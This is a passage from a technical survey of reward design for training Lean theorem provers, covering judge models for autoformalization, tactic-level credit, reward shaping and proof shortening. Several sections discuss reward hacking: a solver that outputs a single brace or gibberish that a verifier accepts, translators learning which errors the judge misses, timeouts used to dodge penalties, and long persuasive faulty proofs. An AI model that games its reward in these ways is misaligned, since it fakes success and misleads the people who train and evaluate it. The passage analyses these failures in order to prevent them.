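Where no reference exists, a model can translate the Lean statement back into words without seeing the original, and a person or another model can compare the two texts. This makes omissions easy to see, such as a translation of the 1983 triangle problem that gives the inequality but leaves out the question of when equality holds. The method works badly when the translating model replaces the literal meaning of the Lean statement with the likely intended one. The CombiBench condition that no number below N is a period looks so much like "N is the minimal period" that a model may write that instead, correcting the mistake about 0 without mentioning it.

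Most developers instead give a judge model both versions and ask whether they match. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses a judging prompt meant to prevent charitable reading. It has the judge list the parts of the problem, then the parts of the Lean statement, and only then compare them, without correcting anything. In one example, the task is to count the ways of giving ten identical balls to six sons so that each gets at least one. The Lean version uses a type that includes 0, but the judge correctly accepts the statement because another condition excludes 0.

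Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well judges do on 92 problems that already had labels. They asked each model about six kinds of error per problem, or 552 questions in all.

| Model | Real errors found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91% | 24% | 55% | $6.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 87% | 30% | 68% | $13.71 |
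| Gemini Flash with reasoning | 85% | 30% | 65% | $8.38 |
| Gemini Flash without reasoning | 80% | 28% | 64% | $0.48 |

These figures imply that roughly 84 of the 552 questions concerned a real error. GPT-5.2 found about 77 of them but also raised about 240 false alarms, objecting to about half of the sound cases. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that always answered "no error" would have been about 85% accurate while finding no errors. Stronger models released since then may do better.

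The judges did best on missing conditions and wrong definitions, and worst on the category that includes contradictory hypotheses. In that category, the best model scored only 0.18 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. However, a prover can look for contradictions itself.

The audit also used models for the narrower job of deciding whether a static checker's warnings, such as a possible division by zero, were real. On 55 hand-labelled warnings, Gemini 3.0 Flash was right about 83% of the time. Treating every warning as real would have been right 76% of the time, because 42 of the 55 were. GPT-5.2 was right 82% of the time and wrongly dismissed seven real warnings. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to filter all of ProverBench, warnings fell from 427 to 277, and they report that no known fault was lost. The filter probably did remove some unknown faults, since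 the seven real warnings GPT-5.2 dismissed came from the same benchmark.

### Two judges and three experts

A trainer who wants clean data can accept only statements that two judges agree are correct. Guo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), using QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B to judge correct formal statements and slightly altered, faulty versions of them.

| Judge | Correct statements accepted | Faulty statements accepted |
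|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 67.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 9.5% |
| Both must accept | 59.7% | 5.8% |

If the two judge models made their mistakes independently, only about 0.8% of faulty statements would pass the vote. The actual rate is seven times higher, so the judges mostly miss the same faults. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and a judge from another developer might improve the vote more.

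Guo and colleagues also compared the judges' vote with the decisions of human experts. Three experts examined each of 100 translations per benchmark and decided by majority. On the smaller edition of FormalMATH, the judges accepted 94.5% of the translations from the researchers' own translator, ATF-32B, and the experts accepted 95%. On CombiBench, the judges accepted far more translations from every translator than the experts did.

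| Translator | Compiles | Judges accept | Experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 63% | 14% | 7% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B | 62% | 36% | 22% |
| ATF-32B | 87% | 65% | 49% |

Even if the judges accepted every Goedel translation that the experts approved, they must also have accepted about 14 faulty ones per 100 problems. About 40 faulty translations compiled, so the judges accepted at least a third of them. For ATF-32B the share is above 40%. These estimates are rough, because the judges' figures average 16 translations per problem and the experts saw fewer. But they are so far above the 5.8% from the test with altered statements that the test was evidently a poor guide to the mistakes translators make in combinatorics.

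Expert review is the best standard available, but it is slow and fallible. An expert also has to check the original problem for errors. One ProverBench entry gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u is y − 2x. The source has swapped x and u. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation but makes the left side of the formula √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. A judge that only compares texts could approve a perfect translation of this false claim, but a search for counterexamples would reject it.

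### What remains after filtering

Suppose a translator produces 1,000 statements that compile, of which 300 are faulty. The two-judge vote accepts 60% of correct statements and 5.8% of faulty ones. It keeps 420 correct statements and about 17 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from 30% to 4%.

Guo and colleagues report a precision of 84% for the vote, but this figure applies to a test with two faulty statements for every correct one. If a trainer's translator makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the statements accepted by the same judges will be faulty. The judges' acceptance rates for correct and faulty statements can be carried over to the new mix, provided that the new faults are about as hard to spot.

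| Assumptions for 1,000 problems | Correct statements kept | Faulty statements kept | Faulty share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faulty, rates as measured | 420 of 700 | 17 of 300 | 4% |
| 60% faulty, rates as measured | 240 of 400 | 35 of 600 | 13% |
| 30% faulty, judges accept 35% of faulty ones | 420 of 700 | 105 of 300 | 20% |
| 30% faulty, up to eight tries per problem | nearly all 700 | 114 of 300 | 14% |

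The third row uses a false-acceptance rate like the one on CombiBench. The last row assumes that the translator always gets the same 700 problems right and the other 300 wrong, and that each verdict is independent. With eight tries per problem, the judges eventually accept almost every correct statement they rejected at first, but they also accept a wrong statement for 38% of the 300 faulty problems. Real translators fix some of their mistakes between tries, so the true figure should be lower, but each retry still gives the judges another chance to accept a wrong statement.

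The method in the first row also discards 280 correct statements. If the judges tend to reject complicated statements, the remaining problems will be easier than the original set.

### Putting the judge in the reward

A trainer can also use the judge's verdict to train the translator. In *FormaRL*, a translation is rewarded if it compiles in Lean and a judge model finds it equivalent to the problem. If the program can't extract a clear verdict from the judge's reply, it counts the translation as wrong. Without the judge, the translator learned to write the same irrelevant statement for every problem.

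Guo and colleagues' translator calls Lean and the two judges while it works and revises its statement after each rejection. They trained it first to imitate attempts that passed, then to prefer attempts that needed fewer revisions. They did not use GRPO because the translator already failed too rarely for GRPO to be efficient.

LongCat-Flash-Prover adopted the same two judges. Their vote is used to select translations for the training data, give the model feedback during translation, and produce the published scores. Translation is one of the tasks in its reinforcement learning, so the vote presumably affects the reward too. With eight attempts per problem, the model passed on 97% of CombiBench with access to the tools and 83% without them. Some of that gain is surely better translation. But a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes the judges, and the model can consult them before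 it answers. Without an expert check, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from learning which errors the judges miss.

The developers also relied on the judges for their proving results. When the judges voted that an official benchmark statement was inconsistent with its problem, the developers replaced it with their own model's translation. That probably explains how the prover could score 97.1% on miniF2F even though the original benchmark contains unprovable problems. Judging errors could therefore also have changed which theorems the prover had to prove.

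### Can a translator learn to fool its judge?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied a related case in which they trained models to solve mathematical problems in ordinary language and a verifier compared each final answer with a known one. Verifiers built from handwritten rules were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers because these were written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Asking a small language model to reconsider the rejected answers raised the trained solver's average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

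The researchers then trained that small model specifically for verification. On a fixed test, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward suddenly climbed while the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The solver had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a solver is optimized against it.

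The solver did not exploit the untrained version in this way, although that version accepted 24% of empty-symbol answers when the researchers tried them. They suspect the solver was too weak to find the trick. Larger judges were usually, but not always, harder to fool. A verifier that outputs only a verdict, with no written reasoning, did much better. It accepted at most about 1% of attacks of the main kinds, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout a training run.

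A translator has less room for crude tricks, because gibberish doesn't compile. It can still write a persuasive comment in the Lean file or give an irrelevant theorem a relevant-sounding name, but a trainer can remove comments and rename every theorem before the judge sees the file. A harder problem is a translator that learns to make errors the judge tends to miss, such as leaving out a guard in a combinatorics problem. Those statements look normal, so there may be no sudden jump in reward to reveal the problem. The judge also has a harder task than Huang's verifiers, which had a correct answer to compare with.

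Learned judges are still needed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are difficult to check, and no set of handwritten rules can decide whether a Lean statement matches a paragraph of English. But relying on a judge changes the guarantee, because confidence that the formal statement matches the original problem now depends on the judge's error rate. Training the translator against the judge can raise that rate unnoticed.

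A trainer can limit the damage by giving a reward of 0 whenever Lean verifies a disproof of the statement or a contradiction in its hypotheses, whatever the judge's verdict. Experts, or at least a judge that plays no part in the reward, also need to remeasure the error rate during training. If experts examine 100 randomly chosen accepted statements and find no fault, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a rate that high would produce a faultless sample only about one time in twenty. Checking 100 statements is little work for a dataset of several hundred thousand, but it has to be repeated as the translator changes.

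## What can the reward measure besides success?

A strict checker and faithful statements make a reward of 1 trustworthy, but they don't help a model that never gets one. On the hardest theorems, every attempt in a group usually fails, so GRPO provides no training signal. Researchers have tried scoring something besides success, such as the number of correct steps, and changing the task so that the model succeeds more often. However, the model can increase each added score without proving the theorem.

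### Credit for individual tactics

When a proof fails, Lean's messages give the position of each error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* turns those positions into rewards as follows:

1. The training program parses the proof into tactics and sorts them by where they start in the text.
2. It finds the first tactic for which Lean reports an error.
3. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.1.
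4. The program subtracts the share of the group's attempts that passed from each tactic's score.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token, which usually belongs to a name such as `apply` or `have`.

The experiment used groups of four attempts. If one of the four passes, the tokens get these advantages:

| Token | Ordinary GRPO | Tactic credit | Total |
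|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| First token of a valid tactic in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of the failing tactic or a later one | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The failing step's penalty is only about 6% larger than that of the valid steps before it. The extra weight on the choice of tactic is a bigger change. If all four attempts fail, the ordinary advantages are zero, and the tactic credit is −0.05 for valid steps and −0.1 for the rest. The group now provides a training signal, but it is entirely negative, so even the valid steps become slightly less likely.

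The researchers tested the method on STP, a prover that Dong and Ma had trained by self-play, and on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after extra training on STP's proofs. Both provers have 7 billion parameters.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, no further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| STP, outcome only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
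| STP, outcome and tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek, no further training | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek, outcome only | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek, outcome and tactics | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Tactic credit never did worse than outcome-only training in these eight comparisons, but its gains on miniF2F were one to three problems out of 244. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from locating the error. When the researchers gave valid and failing steps the same score of −0.1, STP reached 57.7% and 58.7% on miniF2F, about the same as before, although it solved roughly two fewer problems on ProofNet. Spreading the credit over all of a tactic's tokens lowered the miniF2F score at 64 attempts to 57.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from emphasizing tactic names.

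The rule penalizes everything after the first error, on the grounds that later steps build on an invalid beginning. This makes sense when each step depends on the one before it, but it's too harsh for a proof that splits into cases. If the proof of the first case fails, Lean can still check a separately marked proof of the second, yet the rule penalizes that second proof even if every step in it is correct.

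The position of the first error is also a poor measure of progress. In one failed attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which could not finish the proof because it handles only linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The substitutions were valid but did not help prove the result, and they received only the smaller penalty. A model could learn to write many such steps, though average proof length stayed stable in this experiment.

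A proof can also avoid penalties by timing out. When Lean exceeds its time limit, the outcome and tactic scores are both 0, which is better than a penalty of −0.05 or −0.1. In a group where every attempt fails, this favours proofs that time out over proofs that fail quickly. Scoring timeouts at −0.1 would remove this incentive.

### Counting the remaining goals

Lean also reports how many goals remain after each tactic. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) uses this number to train a model that writes one tactic at a time. At each point in a human-written proof, the model proposes several tactics and Lean runs them. The reward is negative for invalid tactics and positive for applicable ones, with a further term for the number of unsolved goals. GRPO compares the proposals with one another, and the program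 then follows the human proof to the next point.

The model gets feedback without having to finish a proof, so a hard theorem provides as much feedback as an easy one. Rajaee and colleagues report that the trained model was more accurate and efficient than the one they started from, which had wasted much of its search on invalid tactics. They also found that training on a fixed set of good and bad tactics was ineffective, so the method needs new proposals from the current model. But the method follows existing proofs, so it cannot train on theorems that nobody has proved.

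The number of open goals doesn't always reflect progress. Splitting "p and q" into two goals is often necessary, but it raises the count. The tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, which leaves the count unchanged but usually makes the goal impossible to prove. Using `sorry` is worse because it closes a goal without proving it, so the step-by-step check has to reject it, as the final check does.

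Ji and colleagues tested a reward of this kind for their Kimina-based prover. A tactic earned max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before), so splitting a goal earned 0, the same as doing nothing, even when the split was necessary. Adding this reward lowered the miniF2F score at 32 attempts from 68.4% to 67.2%, a difference of only three problems. A bonus for powerful automatic tactics such as `ring` and `simp` lowered the score from 68.4% to 68.0%, a difference of one problem. Both rewards applied only to accepted proofs, so they could not have helped on theorems where every attempt failed.

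### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards for steps can change which behaviour pays best. If a trainer pays 0.1 for every goal solved, a model can split goals unnecessarily and collect more. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward for a step, and s and s′ are the states before and after it. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, for example the estimated chance of finishing the proof from there. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Φ is 0 at any state where the attempt has ended, whether in success or failure.

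For example, a three-step proof with discount factor γ = 0.9 might have a potential of 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after one good step and 0.8 after two. Without shaping, the only reward is 1 for a successful third step.

| Step | Potential before and after | Shaped reward if the proof succeeds | Shaped reward if step 3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, then 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, then 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
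| 3 | 0.8, then 0 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |

The discounted total for the successful proof is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.61, compared with 0.81 without shaping. The failed proof totals −0.20, compared with 0 without shaping. Both totals fall by 0.2, the starting potential. This always happens because the formula adds each later state's potential at the end of one step and subtracts it, with the same discount, at the start of the next. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every attempt at a theorem starts from the same state, so shaping lowers every strategy's expected total by the same amount and doesn't change which strategy is best.

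Shaping therefore gives a near miss no more total reward than an attempt that fails at its first step, since both total −0.2. If GRPO compares only the totals, subtracting the group's mean removes the shaping, and a group of failures still gives no training signal. Shaping helps only when the algorithm credits each step separately. It can then reinforce the good opening, which received 0.25, and penalize the last step, which received −0.80.

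*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* interprets its tactic scores as an approximation of this method, but doesn't claim that they are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The scores don't meet the theorem's conditions because the paper constructs a separate potential for each attempt, working backwards from the end with γ = 1. The scores for an accepted proof with three tactics add up to 3, so its starting potential must be −3. The scores for a proof that fails on its third tactic add up to −0.2, so its starting potential must be 0.2. Both attempts start from the same state, and a real potential would give that state a single value.

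A good potential reflects how likely a partial proof is to succeed, which Lean cannot estimate. A trained network can, as AlphaProof's network does by estimating how many more steps a proof needs. Using such an estimate for shaping is comparatively safe because a bad estimate does not change which policy is best, although it can slow learning or leave a limited training run with a worse policy.

### Subgoals and plans

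Another approach keeps Lean's pass-or-fail check but applies it to easier statements. Suppose a proof needs four lemmas, and the model proves each with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so 32 attempts have only a 23% chance of producing a proof. If the trainer instead splits the 32 attempts into eight shorter ones at each lemma, the chance of proving all four is about 79%. The gain depends on choosing good lemmas, since a single false one makes the plan useless.

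For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues had the general model DeepSeek-V3 write a plan in words and a Lean sketch with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. A smaller prover then tried to prove the lemmas. Each lemma gave two training problems, one that allowed the model to assume the earlier lemmas and one that didn't. When the prover solved every lemma, the researchers combined the proofs into a proof of the original theorem. This produced a few hundred complete proofs of theorems that the smaller prover could not prove directly. The larger model learned to imitate these proofs before reinforcement learning.

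The lemmas therefore served as practice problems and examples, while the main reward remained 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. Rewarding each proved lemma directly would encourage a model to write easy ones. Trivial lemmas are common even without that incentive. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) extracted 518,000 theorems from proof sketches and discarded 211,000 (about 41%) as trivial. A plan can also restate the whole theorem as one of its lemmas, which leaves the problem as hard as before.

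Ren and colleagues noticed that early in reinforcement learning, the model's finished proofs often departed from its plans. They added a consistency reward that penalized a proof unless it contained every planned lemma. They say this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figure for the improvement. The reward measures the structure of a proof, so a model could satisfy it by proving the planned lemmas without using them. It also penalizes a model for finding a better proof that omits a planned lemma, which is a good reason to use it only early in training.

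### Feedback within an attempt

A trainer can also make success more common by letting the model see Lean's errors before it submits a final proof. Ji and colleagues had their provers put Lean code between special markers so that a program could find it, run it and return the result. They gave a small format reward for using the markers correctly, around 0.2 compared with about 1 for Lean's verdict. They excluded Lean's messages from the training objective, so the model learned to respond to these messages without learning to predict them.

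Even a small format reward can matter on a hard theorem. Suppose eight attempts all fail, but six use the right format and receive 0.2, while the other two receive 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the format reward were 1. Any other small bonus would have the same effect. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding groups in which no proof passes. The tactic-credit method avoids it by not dividing its extra term by the standard deviation.

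On miniF2F with 32 attempts, the original Kimina model scored 63.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 65.5%, and training with feedback raised it to 68.4%. Counting only the first proof in each attempt, the model trained with feedback scored 64.7%, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning, so its advantage came from revising proofs. It may even have learned to write slightly less careful first proofs, because it could correct them later without penalty, but the difference is only two problems.

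With one revision each, 32 attempts can produce up to 64 proofs. The original Kimina model scored only 67.2% with 128 proofs, so feedback was more efficient for that model than extra sampling. The DeepSeek-based prover had almost no such advantage, scoring 76.6% after revision, while its original model scored 76.2% with 128 proofs. Two further rounds of revision added 0.8 points for the Kimina version and nothing for the DeepSeek version.

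### Learned judges of partial proofs

A trained reward model could in principle detect that a failed proof has the right idea, which Lean's error messages cannot show. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues built *FormalRewardBench* to compare such models without a full training run for each. It contains 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one valid and one faulty proof. Five kinds of fault are covered, with 50 pairs for each: a minimal change to a valid proof, a misleading comment that defends a wrong proof, Python code in place of Lean, a typical model mistake, and a long, sophisticated-looking argument that fails.

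The benchmark tests models in two ways. In the first, the model scores each proof separately and must give the valid proof the higher score. In the second, it compares the two proofs together and must pick the valid one in both orders. Random guessing would score about 50% on the first test and 25% on the second.

| Model | Separate scores | Comparison in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
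| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, trained as a judge | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The specialized provers did badly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B mostly chose whichever proof came first, so it was right 94.9% of the time when the valid proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but it had also generated the faults, so its lead is hard to interpret. Some models trained as judges recognized nearly all the Python code but almost none of the long faulty arguments (100% and 2% for CompassJudger-14B). A prover trained against such a judge would have a strong incentive to write long, faulty arguments that look impressive.

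These results are discouraging, but none of the benchmark's pairs tests the skill a trainer needs most, which is ranking two failed proofs by how close each is to success. Lean can already distinguish a valid proof from a faulty one, so a reward model would be useful for this ranking. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a better score on the benchmark would lead to better training.

A trainer could reserve the full reward for proofs that Lean accepts and use the judge only to rank failures, so that a persuasive failure couldn't score as high as a real proof. But when every attempt at a theorem fails, the judge would still determine the whole GRPO update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also inflates format rewards. The judge would then have the most influence on the hardest theorems, where it is probably least reliable.

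### Shorter proofs

When every attempt passes, the binary reward also carries no information, and proof length can supply some, as it does in AlphaProof's reward. Gu and colleagues instead train a separate model that shortens finished proofs. If the original has length |x| and the new version has length |y|, the reward is

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

provided that Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the original. Otherwise the reward is 0. Cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40 earns 0.6, and copying it unchanged earns nothing.

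A model trained with reinforcement learning shortened miniF2F proofs by 63.6% on average with one attempt per proof, compared with 49.0% for a version trained only to imitate its own successful shortenings. With 32 attempts, the imitation version did slightly better, at 72.3% against 70.9%, because reinforcement learning had made the other model's attempts less varied. Repeatedly shortening the same proofs with the imitation version cut their average length from 334 tokens to 75.

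Lean guarantees that the shortened proofs are still valid, but the model can exploit the length measure by replacing a fast argument with a short command that checks many cases by brute force. Gu and colleagues largely fixed this by measuring Lean's computational effort instead of length when choosing among candidate proofs. This raised the number of miniF2F proofs that ran more than 10% faster than the original from 114 to 138 out of 194.

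Shortening proofs can also help train the prover. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained on shortened proofs scored about two points higher on miniF2F than one trained on the originals. A time limit may have a similar effect. In the tactic-credit experiments, a 15-second limit gave the best overall results, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. The researchers suggest that shorter limits steer the model toward concise proofs. A 5-second limit did worst because it rejected too many valid proofs.

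Ji and colleagues also tried a reward based on the number of tactics, which raised their Kimina-based prover's score from 68.4% to 69.2%. This small gain is hard to interpret because they describe shorter proofs as better, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

### Conjectures of suitable difficulty

Self-play worked for AlphaZero in chess and Go because a program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent. Theorem proving has no such opponent, so STP creates one by alternating between conjecturing and proving. Ren and colleagues describe its conjectures as tractable statements, closely related to the original theorems, that give the prover more chances to succeed.

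A conjecture is most useful when the prover can prove it only some of the time. A simple reward would give the conjecturer 1 if between one and seven of the prover's eight attempts pass, and 0 otherwise. A statement that the prover proves half the time would earn the reward more than 99% of the time, while one that it almost never proves would rarely earn it. As the prover improves, old conjectures become too easy, and the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

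A conjecture written directly in Lean avoids the translation problem because it has no original wording to misrepresent. But a statement can have the right difficulty for bad reasons. If its hypotheses contradict each other and the prover finds the contradiction in half its attempts, the conjecturer gets the full reward. Awkward notation or large numbers can also produce the right difficulty. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* prints a sample from STP's data that concerns groups with at most two elements and breaks off in the middle of a local definition. The prover seems to have to finish the statement as well as prove it. Searching for contradictions would remove some bad conjectures, but Lean cannot check whether the others are worth proving.

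### Denser rewards, more attempts or easier problems?

The table shows how far each method relies on Lean and whether it helps on theorems that the model cannot yet prove.

| Signal | Where it comes from | Does it help when every attempt fails? | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic credit | Lean's error positions | yes, through penalties | valid but useless steps, or timeouts |
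| Step-by-step checks | Lean, along a human proof | yes | legal steps toward an impossible goal |
| Potential-based shaping | usually a learned estimate | only with credit for each step | none in principle |
| Proved subgoals | Lean's verdict on each lemma | yes | trivial lemmas, if the trainer pays for each |
| Consistency with a plan | comparison with the plan | only by favouring the plan | unused lemmas |
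| Format | the model's output text | only by teaching the format | correct format around a useless proof |
| Feedback within an attempt | Lean's verdict after revision | by making success more likely | careless first proofs |
| Learned reward model | a model's judgment | yes | long, persuasive failures |
| Length | Lean's verdict and a token count | no | short but slow proofs |
| Conjecture difficulty | the prover's success rate in Lean | by supplying easier problems | contradictory or artificial statements |

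A reward based on Lean's output can still measure progress poorly. In the olympiad attempt, Lean correctly accepted each substitution, but the reward was meant to measure progress toward a proof. Rewards for proved subgoals and revised proofs keep more of Lean's reliability because Lean still checks a complete proof of a definite statement. A learned reward model keeps the least, since it uses an estimate instead of Lean's check wherever no proof passes.

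None of these experiments compares denser rewards, more attempts and a better curriculum at equal compute. The closest evidence suggests that tactic credit brings a modest improvement for almost no extra training compute. It raised STP's score with 32 attempts from 55.7% to 57.1%. Doubling the number of attempts raised the outcome-only model to 57.9%, but it also doubles the compute used on every theorem the model tries to prove. The small training groups also gave tactic credit an advantage. If the model proves a theorem one time in four, there is a 32% chance that all four attempts fail, but only about a 0.01% chance that all 32 would. With groups as large as DeepSeek's, the benefit could be smaller.

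When the success rate on a theorem is close to zero, more attempts help little, and tactic credit mostly trains the model to avoid invalid steps. Subgoals and easier variants seem more promising for such theorems because they give the model complete proofs to learn from. AlphaProof's gains from training on variants of each olympiad problem also suggest this, although they required far more computation. A fair test would train copies of one prover with equal compute, one using tactic credit, one using larger groups of attempts and one using proved subgoals, then compare them on theorems the starting model had never proved.

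## Can a proof assistant check reasoning written in ordinary language?

Every reward discussed so far is for a model that writes Lean. Most of the reasoning that models produce is prose, and trainers usually reward it by comparing the final answer with a known one. A wrong argument can then earn the full reward if it happens to reach the right answer. The errors are also easy to overlook, because models write so persuasively, as *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A proof assistant can't read prose, but a pipeline can bring one in as follows:

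1. A model splits the argument into steps and notes which earlier steps each one relies on.
2. A translation model turns each step into a formal claim, with the earlier facts as hypotheses.
3. An automatic prover tries to prove each claim and, in some systems, its negation.
4. A program combines the outcomes into a score.

### One argument, step by step

Suppose a model has to find every real number x for which √(x + 6) = x. It writes the four steps in the first column below. The last step is wrong, because √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2.

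| Step in words | Faithful claim in Lean | True? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring gives x + 6 = x² | `√(x + 6) = x → x + 6 = x^2` | yes | the prover runs out of attempts |
| So (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 | `x + 6 = x^2 → (x - 3) * (x + 2) = 0` | yes | the translator omits the premise |
| So x = 3 or x = −2 | `(x - 3) * (x + 2) = 0 → x = 3 ∨ x = -2` | yes | (nothing in this run) |
| Both values solve the equation | `√(3 + 6) = 3 ∧ √(-2 + 6) = -2` | no | the translator reverses the claim |

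With faithful claims and a strong prover, Lean confirms the first three steps and refutes the last. The final column describes an unlucky run in which only the third step gets the right verdict. The first step is true and correctly translated, but its proof needs a lemma about square roots that the prover doesn't find. The translator drops the second step's premise, which leaves the claim that (x − 3)(x + 2) is 0 for every x, and x = 0 refutes it. For the last step, the translator writes `√(x + 6) = x → x = 3 ∨ x = -2`. This means that any solution must be 3 or −2, which is true, but the model's original claim was that both numbers are solutions.

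A proof or refutation of the formal claim also applies to the original prose unless the translation is wrong. A failed attempt to prove the claim does not show whether it is true or false, even when the translation is perfect. A pipeline should therefore record "refuted" and "not proved" as different outcomes.

Combining the outcomes is also difficult. If the pipeline confirms each correct step with probability 0.9, and the steps are independent, it confirms all ten steps of a correct solution only 35% of the time. A rule that requires a proof of every step would therefore reject most good solutions. Rewarding the share of proved steps penalizes good solutions less, but it also rewards padding. The faulty solution above would score 75% with perfect checking, and ten extra lines of correct arithmetic would raise that to 93%.

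### The first systems, in Isabelle

The method grew out of attempts to use prose to guide formal proofs. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) starts with a formal theorem in Isabelle and an informal proof written by a person or a model. A second model turns the informal proof into a formal sketch with gaps, which automatic provers try to fill. For example, one can prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a by writing the right side minus the left as 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28, which is never negative. A sketch could leave two gaps, one for this identity and one for the fact that the expression is never negative, both easy for an automatic prover.

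In this method, the informal proof only has to help find a formal one. If a flawed draft leads to a valid formal proof, the attempt succeeds, and Isabelle has confirmed the theorem but not the draft. In *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024), Zhou, Staats and colleagues instead used Isabelle to check a language model's own solutions to quantitative problems.

### Choosing the best of five answers

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to individual steps of a solution, using Lean. GPT-4o translates each step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove the translated statement. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network then estimates how likely the solution is to be correct, using only the sequence of states and not the solution's text.

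The states are noisy. In solutions to 500 competition problems, GPT-4o turned 30,809 of 43,652 steps into valid Lean, about 71% (the paper gives 72.2%), and the prover proved 81.2% of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. The gap would be modest even with a perfect checker, since a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. But bad translations surely narrow the gap further, because GPT-4o-mini judged that 18.6% of the formal claims matched their steps poorly.

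Liu and colleagues then had four models write five solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and used different scores to pick one. They compared Lean's results with those of Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that predicts from the prose whether the steps so far will lead to the right answer.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One answer | Lean verdicts | Process reward model | Two reward models | Lean and process reward model | Any of the five correct |
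|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 55.1% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 33.0% | 34.7% | 35.6% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.8% | 48.2% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 62.6% |

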